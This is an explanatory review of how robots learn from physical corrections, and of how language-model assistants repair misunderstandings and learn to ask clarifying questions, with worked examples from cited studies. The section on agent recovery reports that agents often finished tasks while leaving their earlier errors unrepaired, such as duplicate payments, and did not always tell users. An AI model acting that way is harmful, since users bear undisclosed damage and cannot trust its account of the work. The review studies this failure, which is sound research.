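The cost of a correction includes the cost of the resulting path and the person's effort. The parameter β determines how closely people's choices follow these costs. If there are two possible corrections and their costs differ by 1, the person picks the lower-cost one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 (as in the Bradley-Terry formula), and over 99% when β is 5.

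Earlier systems typically fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from what the person does and use it to measure the robot's confidence that its features can explain the person's behaviour. If a correction is a good choice under some weighting of the features, that weighting fits well with a high β. If the correction is a poor choice under every weighting, the best fit is a β near 0, as if the person were acting at random. When β is 0, all the weightings predict the same behaviour, so the correction doesn't change the robot's beliefs about them.

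The researchers applied this idea almost directly to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. They used Bayes' rule to compare all 171 combinations of 19 weightings and nine values of β. This comparison would be too slow while someone is pushing a moving arm, so they devised a shortcut for corrections.

### Checking a single push

The shortcut measures wasted effort. The software works out how the push changed each feature, then searches for the gentlest push that would have produced the same changes. The estimate of β is:

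β̂ = k / (2λ × (actual effort − least effort))

Effort is the square of the force, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table can push straight down with very little wasted effort, so someone who pushes mostly sideways probably has a different aim.

Suppose a robot has two features, the cup's height above the tabletop and its closeness to the laptop. A person wants the cup farther from her body and pushes it that way with 6 units of force. Her hand also pushes it down with 2 units and away from the laptop with 1. The three directions are at right angles, and each unit of force moves the cup one centimetre. The table compares her push with that of someone who wants the cup lower and pushes down with 6 units, straying sideways by 1. Both calculations use k = 3 and λ = 1.

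| | Push away from the body | Push towards the table |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the robot's two features | 2 cm lower, 1 cm further from the laptop | 6 cm lower |
| Actual effort | 6² + 2² + 1² = 41 | 6² + 1² = 37 |
| Least effort for the same change | 2² + 1² = 5 | 6² = 36 |
| β̂ | 3 / (2 × 36) = 0.04 | 3 / (2 × 1) = 1.5 |

The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push. To make this possible, the researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded the values of β̂ when the relevant feature was on the robot's list and when it was missing. Suppose a value of 0.04 is nine times as common when the feature is missing as when it is on the list. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 10% chance that the robot's features explain the push.

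Finally, the robot scales down what it learns. With α at 0.1, the ordinary rule would raise the weight on height by 0.2 and the weight on closeness to the laptop by 0.1. Multiplying by 10% reduces these changes to 0.02 and 0.01, so the robot keeps nearly the same plan. The real rule also depends on how well the bent path suits the weights, and it uses a separate β̂ for each feature because people often change several features by accident.

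### What happened with real people

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to a table while it held a cup. When they were told to avoid the laptop, which was on the robot's list, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weighting. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, confidence was low for every weighting.

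Another 12 people each pushed the moving arm to change a particular feature. The researchers then ran the calculation on the recorded pushes with different features removed from the list. On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the relevant feature was on the list (p = 0.0017). But the reported statistics imply that the feature's presence accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂, so a single push is weak evidence of whether the list includes the relevant feature.

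The main test was a user study with 12 participants, 10 of whom had a technical background. The arm carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and participants saw the path they were supposed to teach it. In half the tasks, the robot's list lacked the feature they had to correct. Everyone tried both the ordinary rule and the cautious one, without knowing how either worked.

When the feature was missing, the cautious robot's path stayed significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less. The two rules did not differ significantly when the feature was on the list, so the caution doesn't seem to have done much harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot; for example, they had less need to undo their own corrections. They did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they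 wanted. This isn't surprising, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

### Clumsy pushes and lucky fits

A low β̂ can also come from a clumsy push. The person in the worked example might have wanted the cup lower but shoved it sideways by mistake, which would produce the same numbers. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

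In the experiments, the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and most people lowered it gradually. According to the robot's formula, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. Each demonstration on its own therefore looked like a poor attempt, even though distance from the table was on the robot's list of features, but the robot could infer the right weighting from all 12 together. More feedback can apparently confirm a correct interpretation that one awkward example leaves in doubt.

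The opposite error, in which the robot is confident but wrong, is more worrying. When the participants themselves started from a different position, some who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. A longer list of features would not necessarily prevent this, because it also adds ways to explain a correction by accident. Low confidence is therefore a reason to doubt the robot's interpretation, which may still be wrong when confidence is high.

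One remedy is to let people correct the robot by changing the scene instead of moving the arm. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table's edge. If the person moves the laptop and the arm repeats the same motion, only the laptop's position has changed, so the correction must be about the laptop. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered when people moved the arm, but one did when the laptop was moved. The researchers made these edits themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would think to make them.

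The timing of a correction is also evidence. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned 876 corrections from 120 people into comparisons. For some, they assumed that the corrected path was better than the robot's planned path, and for others, that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse just before the person intervened. The first kind was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and the second for predicting when people would intervene. Neither assumes that the corrected path is ideal, which is sensible because a person who grabs a robot's arm may only be steering it somewhere acceptable.

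### Learning the missing feature

A robot that can't explain a push can ignore it or stop and ask for help. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) developed the second option in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. When the robot's confidence that it can explain the push falls below a threshold, it asks the person for "feature traces". To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable.

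Each trace provides a lot of data because every point on it should have a higher feature value than every later point. A trace with 39 points, the average in the paper's main comparison, gives 741 pairs of points. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then learns from the original push again, this time with a feature that can explain it.

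With ten traces per feature, the method recovered the true reward more accurately than a network that had to learn the whole reward from ten demonstrations. Twelve users also taught features in a simulator, and their results were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. But the researchers had told them which feature to teach. A person who pushes a robot because something feels wrong may not be able to name the feature or demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort, for example, might be too abstract to demonstrate.

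People who can name the relevant feature may find that easier than conveying it through physical corrections alone. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a driver nudges the steering wheel and says "Stay away from the cones!" A language model identifies the features the remark refers to, and the learning rule leaves the others mostly unchanged. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, combining remarks with physical corrections reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from the corrections alone.

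Language models can also extend the list. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model compares a person's demonstration with what the robot would have done, names a feature that might be missing and writes code to measure it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) adds two operations, widening a feature and removing one. After a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", for instance, the robot may start avoiding all electronics and stop tracking an irrelevant bowl. The earlier method, which can only add features, got a perfect score when a feature was missing but 0.59 out of 1 when an existing feature needed widening. Language models rely on what people usually mean, so they can still be wrong about a particular person, who might not mind coffee near a calculator.

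### Asking about a neglected feature

A feature can be on the list and still be unclear. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. A language model filters out features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind.

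Twelve people tried this with a real arm. In one condition the robot named the unclear feature, in another it first showed the path it would currently take, and in a third it only asked for more demonstrations. On a scale where the gap between the worst and best possible paths is 1, naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021. Showing the path made it worse by 0.016, and only asking for more demonstrations made it worse by 0.018.

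This small gain depended heavily on the robot treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the feature it had named. Without that adjustment, the demonstrations people gave after an explanation also made the behaviour worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the adjustment, they no longer differed significantly. Still, people who received explanations reported concentrating on the named feature and let the others vary more, whereas those who had watched the robot's path often picked the wrong feature to correct. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. The study doesn't test whether the robot can find the unclear feature, because the researchers made sure that it always named the right one.

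In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two paths. The robot discards what the first demonstrations suggested about the unclear feature, then picks pairs of paths that differ in it. In a study with 12 participants, discarding this information and explaining what to look for each significantly improved the reward learned from ten choices, and doing both worked better than either alone. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study.

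The explanations also had a drawback. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. In simulations with one unclear feature, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. If people consider only the distance to the laptop when they answer, the robot can't learn how much of that distance they would give up to keep the cup upright.

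## "That's not what I meant": repairing a misunderstanding within a conversation

When someone pushes a robot's arm, the robot has to infer why, but in a conversation people can explain what they meant, and they do so in a fairly regular way. Conversation analysts, who study how people organise everyday talk, call this third-position repair. *Third position repair* (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer, 2023) defines it as a correction that a speaker makes after the other person's reply has revealed a misunderstanding. The original remark is the first position, the reply is the second, and the correction is the third. If the listener notices the problem first and asks what the speaker meant, that is second-position repair (*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, 2026).

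### How a wrong reply exposes the misreading

*No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A user asks for the name of the princess in the film *Frozen*. The system replies that the princess who eventually becomes queen is Elsa. The user writes, "no I mean the name of the younger sister", and the system can now answer that she is Anna.

Before the system replied, neither side had a reason to suspect a problem. *Frozen* has two princesses, but the user was thinking of only one and probably didn't notice that the question fitted both. The reply was the first evidence of which princess the system had picked. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) makes the general point that a reply displays some understanding of the remark before it, which the speaker can then check.

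A short reply can also hide a misreading. If the system had just answered "Elsa", a user who didn't know the sisters' names might have accepted it. When Balaraman and colleagues built their dataset, their source material had mostly short answers, which didn't reveal how the system had interpreted the question, so they expanded them into full sentences.

Mostovaia and Pfeiffer list up to four parts of a repair, in their usual order: an opening such as "no" or "oh", an acceptance of the reply ("I know"), a rejection of the wrong reading ("I don't mean that"), and the correction itself, which often begins with "I mean". To a model, "no" suggests that something is wrong, "I don't mean Elsa" rules out one reading, and "I mean the younger sister" supplies the right one. Speakers often leave parts out, sometimes even the correction, which leaves the model with little more than an objection.

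People also use these repairs when the listener has mistaken the purpose of a remark. For example, a user may ask a coding assistant out of curiosity why it used a loop, and the assistant may apologise and remove the loop. The user then has to explain that it was only a question.

### Two early tests

Balaraman and colleagues' Repair-QA dataset contains 3,305 ambiguous questions, each followed by an answer to the wrong reading. Online workers who knew the right reading wrote two different corrections for each exchange. In a sample of 100 corrections, 93% depended on the earlier conversation in some way, so a model could rarely understand a correction fully without the messages before it.

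In one test, models had to rewrite the original question so that it included the correction. T5, a smaller model trained on 2,657 of the examples, matched the reference wording 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% for OpenAI's GPT-3, which saw only ten examples in its prompt. Because a rewrite can be correct without matching the reference, two of the researchers also rated how well the rewrites avoided the original misunderstanding. GPT-3 scored 4.56 out of 5 and T5 scored 3.53.

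The other test compared GPT-3's answer after a correction with its answer to an unambiguous version of the same question. If GPT-3 had understood the correction, the two answers should have matched. They matched in only 11.7% of cases, or 31.9% when the prompt included ten examples of repairs. Both figures are probably too low, because the test counted "Ministry of Information" as a mismatch for "British Ministry of Information". But the examples nearly tripled the matches without teaching GPT-3 the answers, so many of the mismatches probably occurred because GPT-3 had trouble with the corrections.

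*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) tested models that process both images and text. Online workers told a simulated robot which of ten unlabelled blocks to pick up and where to put it. The robot pointed at its choice, which a script made correct 70% of the time, and the workers corrected it when it was wrong. The resulting dataset, BlockWorld-Repairs, has 795 dialogues, with 629 corrections about which block to move and 635 about where to put it. For a human baseline, 22 people took the robot's role and followed the same messages.

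| Who chose the block | Correct from the instruction | Correct after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, without training on the task | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA, trained on the task | 16% | 60% |
| Idefics2, trained on the task | 21% | 43% |

Someone choosing at random would be right 10% of the time. People still chose wrongly in a quarter of cases after a correction, so many of the descriptions must have been hard to follow. But the three models also struggled where people didn't, picking the right block in only 35% to 45% of the examples that both human participants got right.

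Training on instructions alone did little for corrections, and vice versa. After training only on corrections, Idefics2 reached 58% on corrections but 21% on instructions. The researchers suspected that training on whole dialogues did harm because the model also learned to produce the robot's wrong choice. They kept that choice in the text the model read but trained the model only on the final, correct answer. On the full test set, this raised accuracy after a correction from 26% to 47% for Idefics2 and from 44% to 54% for LLaVA.

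The suspicion seems only partly right. When the researchers excluded only the wrong choice from training and kept the user's messages, Idefics2 improved to 32% but LLaVA fell to 37%. Most of the benefit apparently came from focusing on the final answer. Neither approach clearly helped the models decide where to put the block.

### Finding the turn where the misunderstanding began

In both datasets, the correction comes right after the misreading, but in a longer conversation a misreading can go unnoticed for several turns. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* gives the example of an assistant that asks when the user would like to fly. The user answers, "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m. If it then asks about the price, the user can't tell from the question that it misunderstood, and finds out only when it proposes a morning flight.

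In the paper's method, Loci, the assistant starts with a list of everything the user might want. After each exchange, it records a requirement and crosses off whatever doesn't meet it. If the assistant misreads the user and crosses off what they actually want, further questions can't bring it back, because they only shorten the list.

Suppose there are six flights, and the user asks for a direct one, not before 6 p.m., for less than $200. The assistant records the time as "before 6 p.m." and the other two requirements correctly. Only flight A meets all three recorded requirements, so the assistant proposes it, and the user says no. Since no other flight fits, at least one recorded requirement must be wrong, but the "no" doesn't show which one. If several flights had fit, the assistant might instead have recorded everything correctly and picked the wrong flight.

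For each of the other flights, Loci works out which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if the user wanted that flight. If each requirement has a 90% chance of being right, a flight's weight is the product of 0.9 for every requirement it meets and 0.1 for every requirement it breaks. Dividing that weight by the sum of the weights, 0.333, gives the probability that the user wants that flight.

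| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Recorded requirements it breaks | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 a.m. | 0 | $150 | None | Rejected | 0% |
| B | 2 p.m. | 1 | $120 | Direct | 0.081 | 24.3% |
| C | 7 p.m. | 0 | $170 | Before 6 p.m. | 0.081 | 24.3% |
| D | 8:30 p.m. | 0 | $190 | Before 6 p.m. | 0.081 | 24.3% |
| E | 11 a.m. | 0 | $260 | Under $200 | 0.081 | 24.3% |
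| F | 9 p.m. | 1 | $140 | Direct, before 6 p.m. | 0.009 | 2.7% |

The probability that a requirement is wrong is the sum of the probabilities of all the flights that break it:

P(requirement is wrong) = sum of P(flight) over the flights that break it

For the departure time, this is 24.3% + 24.3% + 2.7%, or about 51%, compared with 27% for the direct flight and 24% for the price. The three figures add up to more than 100% because more than one requirement can be wrong at once. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, as in the spreadsheet example, but here the rejection of one proposal is evidence about several earlier turns. The full formula can also account for some misreadings being more likely than others.

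### Checking, deleting or starting again

Loci then uses these probabilities to find the requirement most likely to be wrong. If that probability is low, the assistant carries on as before. If it is high, the assistant deletes the requirement without asking. If it is in between, the assistant asks the user to confirm the requirement.

Suppose the two thresholds are 30% and 80%. The departure requirement, at 51%, falls between them, so the assistant asks whether the user wants to leave before 6 p.m. The user says no, and the assistant drops that requirement. Flights C and D return to the list, and the assistant keeps the requirements for a direct flight and a price below $200. The direct flight is the next most doubtful requirement, but its 27% is below the lower threshold, so the assistant doesn't question it. If the assistant had deleted that one first, it would have proposed flight B, and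 the user would have rejected that too. Starting again would have discarded both correct requirements, and the assistant might have misread "not before" a second time.

The researchers tested this on a version of Twenty Questions, in which an assistant identifies a hidden animal, food, object or place by asking yes/no questions. In one experiment, they planted errors in how the assistant applied the answers. In another, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, played both the assistant and the user and made its own mistakes. The table shows the average number of extra turns the assistant needed after its first failure, counting each question, check and further wrong guess as one turn.

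| Method of repair | Planted errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Check requirements in random order | 14.8 | 21.9 |
| Check those whose removal brings back most candidates | 13.5 | 21.0 |
| Check those that Loci finds most doubtful | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete those that Loci finds most doubtful | 30.2 | 11.1 |
| Let Loci choose whether to keep, check or delete | 10.0 | 8.1 |

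The third method in the table counts the candidates that come back when each requirement is removed. In the flight example, removing the departure time brings back two flights and removing either of the other requirements brings back one, so this method also picks the time. It assumes that only one requirement is wrong. When the researchers planted exactly one error, counting found it 73.7% of the time, slightly more often than Loci (71.9%). At the highest error rate, failed conversations contained 2.7 errors on average, and the requirement Loci ranked first was a real error 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for counting.

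Llama was bad at finding its own mistakes. When it chose which requirements to check, recovery took 21.2 turns, about as many as checking in random order. The researchers suggest that the beliefs behind the original misreading also distort the model's diagnosis. That seems plausible, but they didn't test whether a stronger model would do better.

Careful checking isn't always worthwhile. In a test based on 346 dialogues about hotels, restaurants and attractions, deleting every requirement that Loci flagged as suspect took 2.1 extra turns, while choosing between keeping, checking and deleting took 2.6. Starting again took only 3.2. The simulated user could reliably restate a lost requirement in one answer, so deleting one did little harm.

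Loci needs a list of possible goals that includes the right one. An airline has such a list, but nobody can list everything "Clean up this file" might mean. The method also assumes that the user has a fixed goal and answers checks reliably. If a user no longer wants a morning flight, Loci will look for a misreading that never happened. All the conversations used simulated users, so the results don't show how patiently real people would answer the checks.

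### How well current models recover

Most chat assistants don't keep a separate list of requirements. They reread the conversation, including their own mistakes. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) showed how much this can matter by splitting requests across several messages. In a typical test, the user first asked how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then supplied the number of snowballs and how fast they melted in later messages. The 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole request at once. They tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then hold on to those answers.

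One of their comparisons helps separate the effect of missing information from the effect of earlier mistakes. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the details as a list in one message. When it received the details one at a time and then the same list at the end, it scored 76.6%. It had all the details both times, so the earlier conversation must have caused the difference. Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new conversation and give all the details at the beginning.

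Much of the drop in performance seems to come from the model's own earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), performance on similar maths problems partly recovered when the researchers removed those replies and kept only the user's messages. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models carried wrong reasoning forward about as strongly as correct reasoning.

Newer models do better in some of these conversations. In the tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 solved 99% of school maths problems when the user gave all the details at once and 96% when the user held back two. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, GPT-4.1's score on problems from the same collection fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. The comparison is loose because Tack and colleagues held back fewer details and introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may have made them easier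 to use. Liu and colleagues found a much larger drop for GPT-5.2, as described earlier.

Holding back two details also lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy on a search task from 65% to 46%. A model that starts searching too early fills the conversation with results for the wrong request, and Tack and colleagues suspect these results distract it later.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model as its own teacher. The teacher received the complete request, and the student learned to match the teacher's behavior when the same information arrived over several turns. Small models from four families then reached 92% to 100% of their performance when given everything at once.

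Users' corrections work more often than not. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that users got a productive outcome 61.8% of the time when they corrected the model or added evidence to clarify the request, and 67.1% when they resolved an ambiguity. Rephrasing the request was less successful. Users restarted within the same chat in only 0.8% of conversations, although the study couldn't count users who opened a new chat instead.

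Recovery is harder once a model has acted on a mistake. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 cases in which an AI agent had just made an error without noticing, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They then had 12 models take over from there. Full recovery meant undoing the error, finishing the task and, if there was a user, telling them what had happened. The best model recovered fully in 16% of cases without help, and in 27% when it received a description of the error and advice on repairing it. Both rates are based on all 129 cases, including 15 errors that nobody could have undone and 57 for which the researchers couldn't establish whether a fix existed.

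In one group of tasks, telling the models that they had made an error, or where it was, made almost no difference. When a fix was known to exist, they corrected the error in 70 of 228 runs with advice on how to repair it, compared with 10 without help. GPT-6.1-sol did much better with such advice on customer service tasks, recovering fully from 13 of 18 fixable errors. Not all the errors in this study were misreadings, but misreading a request can lead to the same kind of damage. Agents can also complete a task without repairing the damage. In another group of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some cases.

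A successful repair changes only the current conversation, unless the product stores it or developers train the model on it. The traveller who has explained "not before 6 p.m." may have to explain it again when booking the return flight in a new chat. A stored note that this user prefers evening flights might prevent this, but it would be wrong if they wanted a late flight only because they had a meeting that afternoon.

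## Training assistants to ask before they answer

Users can correct a misunderstanding only after they have seen a wrong answer, but an assistant can sometimes prevent the misunderstanding by asking a clarifying question first. For example, "Who played Annie?" has at least three answers, because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the film had different stars. An assistant can pick a version and name its star, or ask which version the user means.

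*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether language models notice this kind of ambiguity and whether they act on it. Its 1,000 questions came from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and written out their different readings. The study gave two tests to ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1, from 2025. In the first, each model received an explanation of what an ambiguous question is and judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the second, each model was prompted to answer the questions, and a separate model checked whether each reply contained a clarifying question.

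Nine of the ten models correctly labeled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, while GPT-4 labeled only 15%. When they had to answer the same questions, the ten models asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of them. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made eight of the models ask less often.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
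|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The models rarely asked clarifying questions, but it is less clear whether they recognised ambiguity. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell clear questions from ambiguous ones. A model that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would therefore ask far too often.

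### Why models rarely ask

Su and Cardie attribute this to training on human judgments. If evaluators don't reward a model for saying that a question is unclear, it learns not to say so. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, had already suggested how this might happen. Evaluators usually compare single replies without seeing how the user would respond to a clarifying question or how good the resulting answer would be, so a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a clarifying question.

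This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it. Su and Cardie don't compare models before and after training on human judgments. Their prompt also told the models to answer, so the models may just have been following that instruction.

Zhang and colleagues call their explanation speculation, but they come closest to testing it. They used a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to choose between clarifying questions, then trained three small models on its choices. The final answers improved clearly for one model and changed little for the other two. A reward model trained on single replies is apparently not very good at picking useful questions. But every choice was between two questions, so the experiment doesn't show that such a model scores answers higher than clarifying questions.

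Models may also have less reason to ask for clarification than a question's ambiguity suggests. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 cast gains nothing by asking which film the user means, unless it is prepared to say that it doesn't know the 1967 answer. On AmbigQA, larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing all of them.

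### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues propose that evaluators judge a clarifying question only after seeing the answer it leads to. Several evaluators, each with a different reading of the same request in mind, answer the model's question, read its final answer, and compare that with a direct answer given without asking. The reply that satisfies the most evaluators wins. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

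In the experiments, simulated users replaced the evaluators. The researchers used datasets that list several accepted answers to a question and treated each as the answer one user wanted. A language model that could see that answer then wrote the user's reply to the clarifying question.

Suppose two users ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, one thinking of the 1967 film and the other of the 2016 film. The model can name both casts, but it answers about the 1967 film unless the user specifies the later one.

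| The model's first reply | User thinking of 1967 | User thinking of 2016 | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway." | Right answer | Wrong answer | 50% |
| "Do you mean the book or a film?" | Says "a film", gets the right answer | Says "a film", gets the wrong answer | 50% |
| "Which film do you mean?" | Right answer | Right answer | 100% |

The third reply ranks first, and the tie rule puts the direct answer ahead of the question about the book. If the model knew only the 1967 cast, asking users to specify the film would also satisfy only one of them, so the direct answer would win. The method therefore accounts for what the model knows, which addresses the problem Tang, Tomov and colleagues raise.

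The researchers trained their models with DPO on preferences produced in this way. They scored each answer by F1, which measures how well it matched the answer the user expected. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it always answered directly and 31.5 when, after learning from example questions, it always asked first. It scored 36.5 after training on preferences based on later turns and 30.9 after training on the single-reply judge's preferences.

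Some of the gain from asking probably has little to do with ambiguity. On questions with only one reading, asking first still raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. The simulated user had the answer, and its replies could hint at it even though the researchers discarded any that contained it. Real users who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer, so they can't give such hints.

Models that could choose whether to ask improved less, and the training seems to have taught them much less about when to ask than about what to ask. Llama 3 scored 29.1 and asked for clarification on about 57% of the questions. Llama 2's decisions to ask or answer matched the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% it would have reached by asking equally often but at random.

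### Rewarding what a question reveals

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward these two skills separately. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model by reinforcement learning in conversations with a simulated user. The main tests use questions about company accounts, and 16% of the questions are ambiguous. For example, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" is ambiguous because the accompanying table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

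GPT-4o simulates the user. Its prompt contains the original question, what the user meant (the amount as of December 31, 2019), and the assistant's clarifying question. GPT-4o must reply in fewer than 20 words, give no figures, and reveal only what the assistant asked about. If the assistant asks something vague, such as "Can you provide more details?", the simulated user asks it to be more specific.

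The first part of the reward is for the outcome, and it measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. The second is for the information that a question brings out:

information gain = ln P(correct answer, given the conversation with the user's reply) − ln P(correct answer, given the same conversation without that reply)

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities. Suppose it gives the correct figure a probability of 20% without the reply and 80% after the user specifies 2019. The gain is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question earns 0.42. If the reply only repeats the original request, the probability stays at 20% and the question earns nothing. The formula measures how much the reply helps the model reach the right answer, and so measures only indirectly how much the model has learned about the user's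 intent.

The third part depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous. If it does, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly. Here is how four attempts at the carryforward question might score:

| Attempt | Outcome | Information | Ambiguity bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
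| Answers at once, for the wrong year | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Answers at once, for the right year by luck | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks for "more context", then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.72 |

The training algorithm has the model attempt each request five times and compares each attempt's outcome and ambiguity bonus with the average of the five. The result affects everything the model wrote in that attempt. The algorithm compares the information rewards separately and applies them only to the questions that earned them, so a good question can earn credit even if the model then misreads the table.

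Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Training | Answer score | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when the request is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewarding the outcome only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Outcome and information | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
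| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus did the most to make the model ask questions. The information reward made those questions more useful. In conversations where the model asked something, the answer score was 0.768 with this reward and 0.700 without it. The overall score fell to 0.607 when the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, calculated the information gain.

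Rewarding only the outcome takes the whole conversation into account, yet the model still asked clarifying questions about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. This casts some doubt on the idea that models rarely ask mainly because evaluators judge single replies. One possible reason for the result is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already tries, and this model almost never asked at the start. If so, changing what evaluators see may not be enough to make a model ask.

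CIGAsk asks questions more often when requests are ambiguous, but many of its questions are still unnecessary because clear requests are much more common in this dataset. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask questions on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The same training led to far fewer unnecessary questions on Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. Only about one in six of its questions would be unnecessary, and its answer score was almost as high, at 0.774.

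The reward may encourage some of the needless questions. Asking about a clear request carries a penalty of 0.3, but the question receives a reward of 0.33 if the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 90%. Qwen asked questions on 26.0% of clear requests with the information reward and 16.7% without it.

The trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 9.4% of general-knowledge questions from NQ Open, the source of AmbigQA's questions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it doesn't ask too often. But AmbigQA's annotators found more than half of such questions ambiguous, so the model may instead have learned mainly to spot details that questions about accounts often leave out, such as the year.

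CIGAsk needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training example. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the quality of clarifying questions instead of the final result. A judge model rates each question for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. In a test with simulated customers making bookings and similar requests, this raised the success rate from 25.6% to 46.2%. The method is easier to apply than CIGAsk, but a judge could give a high rating to a well-phrased question whose answer would not affect the result.

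### When a question is worth the user's time

None of these rewards measures what a question costs the user. A simple rule would be to ask if:

(chance of a wrong answer now − chance of a wrong answer after the reply) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the question

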